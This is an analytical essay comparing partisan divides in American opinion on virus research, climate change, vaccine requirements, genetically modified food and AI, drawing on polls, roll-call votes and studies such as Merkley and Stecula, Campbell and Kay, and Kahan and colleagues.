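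The other view is that the subject would not have gotten attention without a partisan fight. Congress had held hearings on laboratory accidents for years with little lasting result. Ebright predicted that if Republicans won either chamber in 2022, reform would be "on the table" for the first time in decades. They won the House, and within two years Congress had passed the declassification law, EcoHealth had lost its funding, and a Senate committee had approved an independent review board.

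But that sequence doesn't prove partisanship was necessary. The pandemic killed more than a million Americans, which would have drawn attention to laboratory safety even if the parties had agreed about its origin. In March 2022, Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, and Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the PREVENT Pandemics Act. It called for research on safety practices, new requirements to report accidents, and a strategy for overseeing the government's high-containment laboratories. Congress included a version of it in a spending law that December. Nikki Teran, a biosecurity specialist at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had welcomed the bill but wished it did more.

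A modest bill with a sponsor from each party became law, while the more ambitious proposal for a review board, which grew out of the fight over Wuhan, has twice cleared a committee and gone no further. Partisanship probably helped to bring the stronger proposal before Congress, since Paul's interest in the subject came from his dispute with Fauci, but it did less to get the proposal passed. Republicans have had the votes to bring it to the Senate floor since 2025, and of Paul's campaigns on the subject, only the one against Fauci dominated the committee in the summer of 2026.

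## Climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food

Americans came to disagree by party about several scientific subjects, including virus research. The partisan divide over climate change developed over about three decades, while the one over school vaccine requirements developed within a few years of the pandemic. Genetically modified food also worried a large share of the public, but Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried.

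Researchers usually explain such differences in one of three ways. People may take cues from politicians, they may doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy, or they may judge evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. More than one explanation can apply to the same issue.

### Climate change since the 1990s

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Among the public, Republicans and Democrats were also about equally likely in the late 1990s to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, according to Dunlap and McCright's *A Widening Gap* (2008).

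By 2001 the parties had started to diverge on climate change, although most people in both still blamed human pollution for rising temperatures. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* compares the 2001 answers with a poll from March 2026. The table adds two Pew results from 2026, one from NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* and the other from Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

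| Answer | Date | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pollution is the main cause (Gallup) | 2001 | 52 | 72 | −20 |
| Human pollution is the main cause (Gallup) | 2026 | 28 | 90 | −62 |
| Worry about it a great deal (Gallup) | Average, 2009–2016 | 15 | 49 | −34 |
| Worry about it a great deal (Gallup) | Average since 2017 | 11 | 69 | −58 |
| Human activity is the main cause (Pew, in NCSE) | 2026 | 21 | 75 | −54 |
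| Favor more federal action (Pew, in Insurance Journal) | 2026 | 31 | 87 | −56 |

Gallup's and Pew's figures on the cause of warming are not quite comparable. Gallup counted independents separately here, while Pew grouped independents who lean toward a party with that party's members, which usually narrows the partisan gap. Pew also let people answer that there was no solid evidence of warming, or that they were not sure.

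On the question of cause, Republicans moved down by 24 points and Democrats moved up by 18. The gap in worry widened by 24 points, and Democrats account for 20 of them. Few Republicans were very worried to begin with, though the share who worried a great deal still fell to a record low of 6 percent in 2026. An account of climate politics therefore needs to explain why Democrats' views changed as well as why Republicans became skeptical.

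The parties disagreed more about where COVID-19 came from than about whether to continue the virus experiments. They are more than 50 percentage points apart on climate change, whether the question is about the facts, concern or policy. The gap on federal action has been at least 51 points throughout the ten years that Pew has asked about it.

Congress divided too, according to the roll-call records of the two chambers.

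| Vote | Result | Republicans voting yes (%) | Democrats voting yes (%) | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate resolution on climate treaties, 1997 | 95–0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| House bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, 2009 | 219–212 | 5 | 83 | 78 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, House, 2022 | 220–207 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The 2009 vote is the best evidence of the three because climate policy was the bill's main purpose. The 1997 resolution was about the terms of a treaty, so senators with very different views on climate change could support it. The Inflation Reduction Act also dealt with taxes and drug prices, which gave Republicans other reasons to oppose it. In 2003, the Senate rejected a limit on emissions sponsored by John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat. Six Republicans voted for the limit.

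### Following politicians, or reacting against them

Few people have time to read climate research, so most rely on someone they trust. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that voters are especially likely to do this on climate because the science is so unfamiliar to most of them. This shortcut is unreliable because people may adopt their party's position without checking whether it is right. They may also reject an idea because the opposing party supports it.

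In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested whether that had happened on climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a yearly measure of climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014, and a quarterly one from 2001. They then used software to analyze news coverage over the same period and compared its content with the trend in skepticism. Cues from politicians, particularly Democrats, rose and fell with skepticism, and the pattern held among Republican voters. They concluded that Republicans had become more skeptical partly in reaction to what Democratic politicians said.

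Two trends can move together without one causing the other, so Merkley and Stecula added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The experiment strengthens the case, but the historical data remain ambiguous, because Democrats tended to be in the news about climate change when they were proposing action on it, as in 2009. Republican voters may have been reacting to the proposals rather than to the party.

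An earlier episode fits their account. In the fall of 1997, the Clinton administration campaigned for the climate treaty that countries were about to negotiate in Kyoto. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed the public before and after that campaign. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart.

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) suggests that Republican doubt about climate change comes from politicians' messages rather than a general distrust of science. How much political news conservatives followed was perhaps the best predictor of whether they doubted climate change, but it did not predict whether they doubted evolution. If general distrust were the cause, following the news should have made a similar difference to both. Tesler also found that public opinion on warming changed when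 politicians' messages did, in comparisons across time, between countries and in experiments.

An experiment with real news articles gives the best reason for caution about the power of party cues. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, argued that earlier experiments had used artificial texts with blunter cues and less policy information than real news. Skytte took 70 published articles about political proposals, made a version of each without the party cues, and showed one version or the other to 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on people's opinions of the policies. This suggests that a politician cannot usually make an issue partisan with a few remarks. It does not rule out a large effect on climate opinion, because seeing one article is very different from hearing the same cue for 20 years.

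### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem is real because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Troy Campbell, who tested the idea with Aaron Kay at Duke University, said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." This reasoning is a logical mistake, because the cost of a carbon tax has no bearing on how much the planet will warm.

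Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, ran four studies. The main climate experiment worked like this:

1. Campbell and Kay gave participants one of two similar speeches about how the United States could help stop climate change.
2. In one speech the country would do so through new technology, and in the other it would lead the world in restricting emissions.
3. Participants then said whether they thought humans were causing climate change and whether they agreed with a warming projection by the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science.

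Both speeches made the same scientific claims. According to IFLScience, 22 percent of Republicans who got the speech about regulation accepted the projection, compared with 55 percent of those who got the speech about technology. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) gives 17 and 64 percent. It is unclear why the sources differ, but the gap between the two groups is large in both, at 33 and 47 points. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, reports the same pattern for the question about human causes.

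In another study, Campbell and Kay asked only Republicans about air pollution. Those with strong free-market beliefs were especially likely to accept the American Lung Association's warnings when the proposed response suited those beliefs. In the fourth study, people on the left showed the same tendency, as supporters of gun control became more skeptical about a crime problem when the remedy conflicted with their view. Solution aversion is therefore not limited to conservatives, and which party shows it should depend on the remedies under discussion.

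It explains well why Republicans rather than Democrats became the climate skeptics, since most of the prominent remedies involved regulation or taxes, but it is a poor explanation of the timing. By 2001, the Kyoto treaty had already made emissions limits the best-known remedy, yet 52 percent of Republicans still attributed warming to human pollution. That share later fell to 28 percent, so something else must have changed, and the most likely candidate is politicians' messages.

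The Inflation Reduction Act is another difficulty. It relied mainly on tax credits for clean technology and did not tax carbon, which should have made it easier for Republicans to accept, but no Republican in Congress voted for it. The test is imperfect because subsidies are also a form of government intervention. Still, by 2022 a milder policy was not enough to bring the parties together.

Politicians probably divided over climate change before voters did. The Clinton campaign came before the gap in public opinion that pollsters measured in 2001, and Merkley and Stecula's evidence also suggests that politicians divided first. Few climate bills reached the floor of Congress, so votes there are poor evidence of when the parties divided. They could have been drifting apart for years before a vote showed it.

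### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) can both spread through sex, and they can cause liver cancer and cervical cancer, respectively. The CDC recommended vaccinating all young people against both. States across the country added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little argument. Legislators in dozens of states considered requiring the HPV vaccine too, but in the first few years all but one of those states rejected it.

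Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame how Merck introduced its HPV vaccine, Gardasil, in 2006. Merck asked for fast-track approval, which regulators could grant only for girls and women because cervical cancer was the danger that justified the faster review. The press soon wrote about a "promiscuity" vaccine for schoolgirls. Merck then funded a national campaign, run by Women in Government, to make the vaccine compulsory. Religious conservatives knew the group for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion.

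States can normally require a vaccine without a campaign, because legislatures leave the decision to public health boards, which take up the CDC's recommendations out of the public eye. States required the hepatitis B vaccine this way, and most parents heard about it from a pediatrician they had chosen, whereas parents heard about the HPV vaccine from news reports of a fight between religious conservatives and liberals. Kahan and Landrum point out that some religious groups had promised not to oppose approval of the vaccine as long as nobody tried to make it compulsory.

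The comparison with hepatitis B is persuasive but imperfect. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to child at birth, so doctors could present the vaccine as protection for babies. Regulators licensed the first hepatitis B vaccine in 1981, not in the late 1990s as Kahan and Landrum say. The CDC recommended it for all infants in 1991, so many parents already knew it as a childhood vaccine when states began requiring it for older children. A new vaccine for 11-year-old girls might have met more resistance even if Merck had done nothing unusual.

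### Judging evidence as a member of a group

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, uses the two vaccines to illustrate identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence in the way that keeps one in good standing with one's group. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but an unpopular opinion can lose that person friends, so people may be better off believing what their group believes. Kahan argues that people who reason well are also good at finding grounds for such beliefs, so the most scientifically literate people should disagree the most on a divisive subject.

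Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested the theory in *Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why?* while states were still debating the vaccine. They classified people by their values instead of their party. Those who favored traditional gender roles and family autonomy tended to think the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, while people with egalitarian and communal values tended to think the opposite. Giving both groups balanced, accurate information made them disagree more.

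The researchers then invented public health experts and attributed arguments about the vaccine to them. A separate set of people had guessed each expert's values from how the expert was presented. When an expert who seemed to share participants' values argued for the side they already favored, and an expert with opposing values argued against it, the groups disagreed more. When the experts swapped sides, the disagreement disappeared. Kahan adds in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that news reports describing the vaccine as a source of group conflict also increased polarization.

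This suggests that the public disagreement was avoidable. Participants gave experts' opinions a lot of weight and divided only when the experts appeared to belong to opposing camps.

One objection is that people can produce the same results without protecting an identity. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that most experiments of this kind cannot separate loyalty to a group from a person's existing beliefs. Someone who has heard for years that a vaccine is dangerous has an ordinary reason to doubt a study that found it safe, just as a physicist would doubt a report of a perpetual motion machine. Members of different groups have often heard different things, so they can disagree about new evidence even if each is trying to be accurate.

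The theory also explains divisions better than it predicts them. Kahan and Landrum say that no risk is bound to divide people, whatever its characteristics, and that everything depends on how the public first encounters it. That may be true, but it does little to help predict which risks will become partisan.

Some evidence suggests that identity matters once a subject is political. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* describes an experiment, on a nationally representative sample, in which researchers told people that scientists agree humans are causing warming. Partisan identity reduced the effect of that message, and politicizing the science reduced it even more.

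Party cues explain the HPV dispute less well. In 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered schools to require the vaccine. He was popular with religious conservatives, so he was well placed to persuade them to accept it. But the Republican-controlled legislature overturned his order. This is an imperfect test, because news of Merck's contributions to his campaign had damaged his case. Still, conservatives evidently formed their opinions without waiting for a Republican leader to guide them.

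Solution aversion also explains part of the dispute, because opponents objected most to compulsory vaccination. Activists and politicians divided over the HPV vaccine before most parents had heard of it, and they divided along religious and cultural lines as much as partisan ones.

### School vaccine requirements after 2020

Before the pandemic, most Republicans and Democrats thought schools should require the standard childhood vaccines. Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) asked whether healthy children should need the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to attend public school. Republican support fell from 79 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2023 and 52 percent in October 2025. Support among all adults fell from 82 percent in 2019 to 69 percent in 2025, and Pew describes Democratic support as stable.

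A rough partisan gap follows from these figures. If Republicans and Democrats, including people who lean toward each party, are about equally numerous, the national share is roughly the average of the two:

2019: (79 + 85) ÷ 2 = 82, a gap of about −6 points

2025: (52 + 86) ÷ 2 = 69, a gap of about −34 points

Almost all of the change came from Republicans. Some of it could be sorting, since people who distrust vaccines may have moved to the Republican Party. But if voters had only changed parties, national support would have stayed the same. It fell by 13 points, so some people must have changed their minds.

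The gap depends heavily on the question asked. The table includes a Harvard and de Beaumont Foundation survey of 2,509 adults, reported in CIDRAP's *4 in 5 Americans support childhood vaccine requirements, poll finds*, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

| Answer | Date | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence that the childhood schedule is safe (Pew Research Center) | October 2025 | 32 | 71 | −39 |
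| Schools should require the MMR vaccine (Pew Research Center) | October 2025 | 52 | About 86 | About −34 |
| Schools should require vaccines against preventable diseases (Harvard, in CIDRAP) | March 2025 | 68 | 90 | −22 |
| The MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks (Pew Research Center) | October 2025 | 78 | 92 | −14 |
| Vaccines for diseases like measles are safe for children (Reuters/Ipsos) | February 2026 | 81 | 92 | −11 |

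Harvard may have found more Republican support than Pew did because it asked people whether they agreed with a statement in favor of the requirement, and some respondents agree with almost anything. Support was higher still in KFF's *Most Parents Nationally and in Florida Want Schools to Require Vaccines*, which asked about a requirement that allowed for medical or religious exceptions. Three-quarters of Republican parents said that schools should require measles and polio vaccines. Many Republicans who object to a strict requirement may accept one with exceptions, which most states already have.

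The parties disagree more about requiring the MMR vaccine than about the vaccine itself, which is the opposite of the pattern in virus research. Nearly half of Republicans no longer support the requirement, but 78 percent still think the vaccine does more good than harm. This counts against solution aversion, because many Republicans dislike the requirement without denying the facts behind it. In the Harvard survey, opponents of school requirements likewise mentioned parental choice more than safety. Solution aversion better explains views of the vaccine schedule as a whole, since Republicans doubt both the government's recommendations and their safety.

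The partisan split over COVID-19 vaccines probably spread to older vaccines. Ashley Kirzinger, who directs survey methods at KFF, told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2025) that she thought the split was now affecting other vaccines. She also said KFF's polling suggests that party identity drives views of vaccines, not the reverse.

*Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have “spilled over” to other, unrelated vaccines* tried to measure this by comparing a survey from August 2018 with one from April 2023. Conservatives in the later survey had more negative views of the flu, HPV, MMR and chickenpox vaccines, and liberals had more positive ones. But the surveys had only 165 and 243 respondents, recruited through two different websites. The first survey also had not asked about politics, so the researchers had to guess who was conservative from details such as age, race and where people grew up.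 Pew's much larger surveys are better evidence of the Republican decline, and they show no matching rise in Democratic support for school requirements.

By the end of 2021, politicians had divided along party lines over COVID-19 vaccine mandates. In September, President Biden announced that large employers would have to require their workers to be vaccinated or regularly tested. In December, the Senate voted 52 to 48 to overturn the rule. All 50 Republicans and 2 of the 50 members of the Democratic caucus supported overturning it, a difference of 96 percentage points between the parties.

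As on climate change, Republicans seem to have reacted against Democrats more than they followed their own leader. Donald Trump's administration had paid to develop the vaccines, and he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, where some of his supporters booed. If Republicans had simply followed Trump, they should have become more favorable to vaccination. But other Republican politicians and conservative media gave them the opposite message, so party cues may still have mattered.

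School vaccine requirements followed a different order, with Republican voters turning against them before the party's national leaders did much about them. Most of the decline in Republican support had happened by 2023, well before Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025 and before Florida announced plans to end its school mandates that September. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) reports that by October 2026, federal policy had shifted toward fewer routine vaccines and more individual choice, while vaccination rates were falling and measles was resurging.

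The newest polls do not show the parties moving as far apart on vaccines as on climate change. In October 2026, KFF (2026) found that members of both parties had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines, shortly after Trump ordered changes that included splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate shots. In late November, YouGov (2026) found that 30% of Republicans said American children get too many vaccines. Brenan (2026) reported for Gallup the same month that more than seven in ten Americans supported childhood vaccination. Support was still lower than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans.

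### Genetically modified food

Americans have been more worried about genetically modified food than scientists have. In a 2014 Pew survey, 57 percent of adults said it was generally unsafe to eat, while 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said it was safe. In May 2016 the National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no solid evidence that food from genetically engineered crops was riskier to human health than other food.

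Public worry about genetically modified food barely differed by party. In a 2016 Pew survey, 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats said it was worse for people's health than other food. The partisan gap on the causes of climate change was already 20 points in 2001.

Republicans were no quicker than Democrats to dismiss the danger of genetically modified food, although solution aversion would have predicted that they would be. The main proposal was to make companies label the food, which is a form of government regulation. One possible reason is that a label bans nothing and leaves shoppers to decide, which conservatives who value individual choice might even like. Campbell and Kay's experiment contrasted technology with restrictions on a whole economy's emissions, and such restrictions threaten free-market beliefs much more than a label does.

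Congress was more divided over labeling than the public was. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014, and food companies wanted Congress to preempt it, or override it with federal law, before it took effect in July 2016. In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 to block state labeling laws and leave labels voluntary, with most Republicans in favor and most Democrats opposed. A similar bill failed in the Senate the following March.

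Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, then negotiated a compromise. Companies would have to disclose genetically modified ingredients, but could do so with text, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. States could not impose different labels. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont opposed the deal because it replaced his state's stricter law.

The Senate passed the labeling bill 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it on July 29, 2016. Republicans had 54 seats in the Senate and 247 in the House, so at least 9 senators on the Democratic side and at least 59 House Democrats must have voted for it. Supporters of labeling won a national requirement, and the food industry avoided 50 different state laws.

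The 2015 vote shows that politicians can divide over an issue without voters following them. The vote split along party lines, but Pew's 2016 survey, which came within a year of it, found no such gap among the public. One reason is that few voters were paying attention. Only 16 percent of adults in the survey said they cared a great deal about the issue. In 2013, when Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University asked people what information they would like added to food labels, just 7 percent mentioned genetic modification without prompting.

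But the issue was less obscure than virus research had been before the pandemic. Voters in California, Washington and Oregon narrowly rejected labeling in statewide ballots between 2012 and 2014, after campaigns in which food and seed companies spent tens of millions of dollars. The campaigns mostly set companies against consumer and environmental groups, and focused on the price and safety of food. Democrats from farming states often sided with the growers, so the party had no single position for voters to follow or resist. As a result, opinions about the food never became a sign of which party someone supported.

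## What polls show about AI

In late September 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports these figures from a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press ran with NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The gap of roughly 25 points is far wider than the one-point gap on genetically modified food. It seems to be recent, since Republicans were the more worried party a few years earlier.

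### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked several times whether people are more concerned than excited about AI's growing presence in daily life. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By June 2025, this gap had closed.

The table lists that result alongside four polls from 2026. Two are YouGov polls, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026). Another is *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI.

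| Answer | Date of poll | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing "too fast" (AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders) | September 24–28, 2026 | About 50 | About 75 | About −25 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | September 18–21, 2026 | 29 | 53 | −24 |
| More concerned than excited (AI Policy Institute) | June 10–11, 2026 | 52 | 61 | −9 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | May 29–June 1, 2026 | 66 | 71 | −5 |
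| More concerned than excited (Pew, in Tech Brew) | June 2025 | 50 | 51 | −1 |

Most of the rows are based on different questions, so it is hard to tell whether Democrats have steadily become the more worried party, as they appear to have. For example, fewer people in either party will answer "very serious" than "more concerned than excited," because it is a stronger answer.

The best comparison is between the two questions about speed. From June to September, the Republican share fell by about 16 points and the Democratic share rose by about 4. If YouGov interviewed its usual 500 or so people from each party and AP-NORC about 900, chance could explain a change of about 8 points in the gap between the parties before weighting, but the gap changed by about 20. AP-NORC selects people at random for its panel, while YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, and that difference could account for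 some of the remaining change.

Politics may explain more of the shift. In September, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, while President Trump opposed one and attacked AI "doomers" online. If Republicans took their cue from Trump, that would explain why most of the shift was among them. We could be confident of this only if the same pollster had asked the same question before and after his remarks.

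### Loss of control, jobs and data centers

People who think AI is moving too fast may have reasons unrelated to the risk of losing control of it. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also brought up the film *The Terminator*. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, was deeply concerned about AI's effects on children.

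Democrats and Republicans agree much more on questions about control itself. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. The parties differed by one point on whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The sample included about 339 Republicans. Assuming a similar number of Democrats, the margin of error on the difference between the parties is around 7 points, so neither gap is clearly different from zero.

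The AP-NORC poll is a useful check on these agree-or-disagree results because its question was about importance instead. About 8 in 10 adults, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

How many Americans expect AI to cause a catastrophe depends heavily on the question:

- In September 2026, 63 percent told Politico there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.
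- Later that month, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument around the start of June, only 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

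Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could truthfully answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third. All three figures are national totals, so they do not show whether the parties disagree. Quinnipiac also found that more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

The parties are further apart on jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026. Among respondents with jobs, 50 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans worried that they could lose work or hours because of AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

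Data centers divide Democrats and Republicans by a similar amount. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) shows that 57 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans oppose new ones in their area. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 69 percent of Democratic voters and 43 percent of Republican voters wanted limits on building them, a 26-point gap, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The poll also found that 62 percent of all voters feared AI could slip out of control and endanger humanity's future.

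Yet in November, opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centers and similar developments. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in those votes. Republicans may object more to a data center planned for their own town than to data centers in general. The contests also took place only where the subject was already a local issue, so they are a poor guide to the country as a whole.

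The partisan gap in concern about AI's environmental impact falls between these results. A 2025 poll described in EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* found a 13-point difference between the parties, smaller than for any other industry in the poll.

### Support for regulation

In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats supported stricter AI regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). The poll came three weeks after Trump's attacks on "doomers," so his opposition had not turned most Republicans against new rules.

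Republicans held similar views in the spring. In May, only 13 percent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 told Politico that the federal government should stay out of regulating AI and leave it to the market. About three-quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to follow.

The partisan gap varies widely from poll to poll. The table includes a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters (Balara, *Fox News Poll*, 2026) and a Vanderbilt University poll from Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). It also includes *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results from 1,007 likely voters, which is weaker evidence because its pollster is unnamed.

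| Answer | Date | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support stricter government regulation (Reuters/Ipsos, in International Business Times) | Ended October 5, 2026 | 61 | 80 | −19 |
| Put safety ahead of innovation (*Trump and AI*) | September 15–16, 2026 | 73 | 80 | −7 |
| Prefer mandatory standards to no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | June 10–11, 2026 | 77 | 82 | −5 |
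| Put protecting the public ahead of innovation (Fox News, in Balara) | May 15–18, 2026 | 77 | 83 | −6 |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg, in ScienceBlog) | February 17–March 20, 2026 | 53 | 77 | −24 |
| Favor regulating AI (Vanderbilt, in Axios) | Published March 5, 2026 | 61 | 56 | +5 |

The Annenberg question partly measures opinion of the government in office. A Republican who wants rules for AI may not want to criticize a Republican administration for failing to write them. Fox News asked only what regulation should prioritize, which avoided this problem. Reuters/Ipsos asked about "stricter" regulation, which also implies that current rules are too weak. That may be why its gap is closer to Annenberg's.

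ScienceBlog's own figures show a 24-point gap between the parties on AI regulation, although it wrote that the usual gap "shrinks to almost nothing." The Annenberg survey did find that a majority in each party had the same complaint.

The two largest gaps in the table, from the spring and October, are similar, so the polls don't clearly show the parties moving apart on regulation after Trump's September remarks. These gaps are also similar to the 19- and 28-point gaps on virus research in June 2021. By that measure, opinion on AI policy is already about as partisan as opinion on gain-of-function research was a year after the pandemic began.

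The AI Policy Institute's report gives the most detail on specific rules, but it plays down disagreement. It calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest in the study was 11 points, on controlling exports of AI to hostile countries. Yet it found a 14-point difference on data centers, with 63 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans saying they would rather ban a local data center than allow one with no AI rules. The respondents came from online panels that anyone could join. The "no regulation" option also placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which may have discouraged people from choosing it.

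In the report, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72 to 61 percent), national security testing of the most capable models (65 to 56 percent) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71 to 65 percent). Democrats were more likely to support government-led safety standards (67 to 61 percent). Only 20 percent of Republicans and 16 percent of Democrats supported preemption, which would bar states from regulating AI.

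### Trust in the government and AI companies

Democrats now trust the government to regulate AI less than Republicans do, a reversal of the parties' earlier positions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
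| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70 | 54 | +16 |
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61 | 74 | −13 |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60 | 59 | +1 |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53 | 65 | −12 |

The gap in confidence in the government moved by 29 points in two years. The obvious reason is the change of president, as with Gallup's question about government power. In the 2025 Pew survey that Tech Brew described, only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, but 54 percent trusted the European Union, so Democrats have not turned against regulators in general. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and about a third trusted the European Union.

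A change of president explains the gap over companies less directly, since the companies did not change owners. One possible explanation is that voters now associate many of them with Trump. The Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the reputations of well-known companies, offers some support for this. In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it was 12 points higher, Axios reported. The difference also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. These differences are in reputation scores, so they can't be compared with the partisan gaps in the tables.

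Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between the parties. Earlier in 2026, the company had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Opinion of OpenAI became much more partisan, which a company's relationship with Trump explains better than fear for jobs does, although two companies are too few to be sure. Axios suggests that Democrats have come to view the industry less favorably partly because young people, who tend to vote Democratic, fear for entry-level jobs. But Anthropic sells similar technology, so this fear cannot easily explain the difference between the two companies.

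Views of AI itself also differ by party. In April 2026, 53 percent of Republicans viewed it favorably, while 61 percent of Democrats viewed it unfavorably, according to Fox News (2026). That leaves at most 39 percent of Democrats with a favorable view, at least 14 points below Republicans.

Republicans are still wary of AI companies, and more than half told Pew they had little or no confidence in them. Just before the November election, a University of Southern California survey found that distrust of large technology companies crossed party lines (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

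The partisan gap on AI is largest when poll questions name politicians. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, the parties were 65 points apart on AI, though this was the smallest gap of any policy area in the survey. Twenty-four percent of respondents thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI, compared with 7 percent on immigration.

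### China and other countries

The parties disagree more when a question about AI involves other countries. In May 2026, Fox News asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose acting independently, a gap of about 20 points. In the same poll, the parties differed by only 6 points on whether to put the public interest ahead of innovation.

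Other polls found more agreement on international coordination. In a June AI Policy Institute poll, 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans supported coordinating standards with allies. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that large majorities of both parties favored treaties to regulate large-scale AI programs.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. "Allies" excludes China, and Fox News, unlike the AI Policy Institute, offered acting independently as an alternative. That option may have prompted people to answer according to their general views on American independence. A politician arguing against an AI treaty would probably use similar language, so the Fox News result may better predict how opinion would divide during a real campaign over one.

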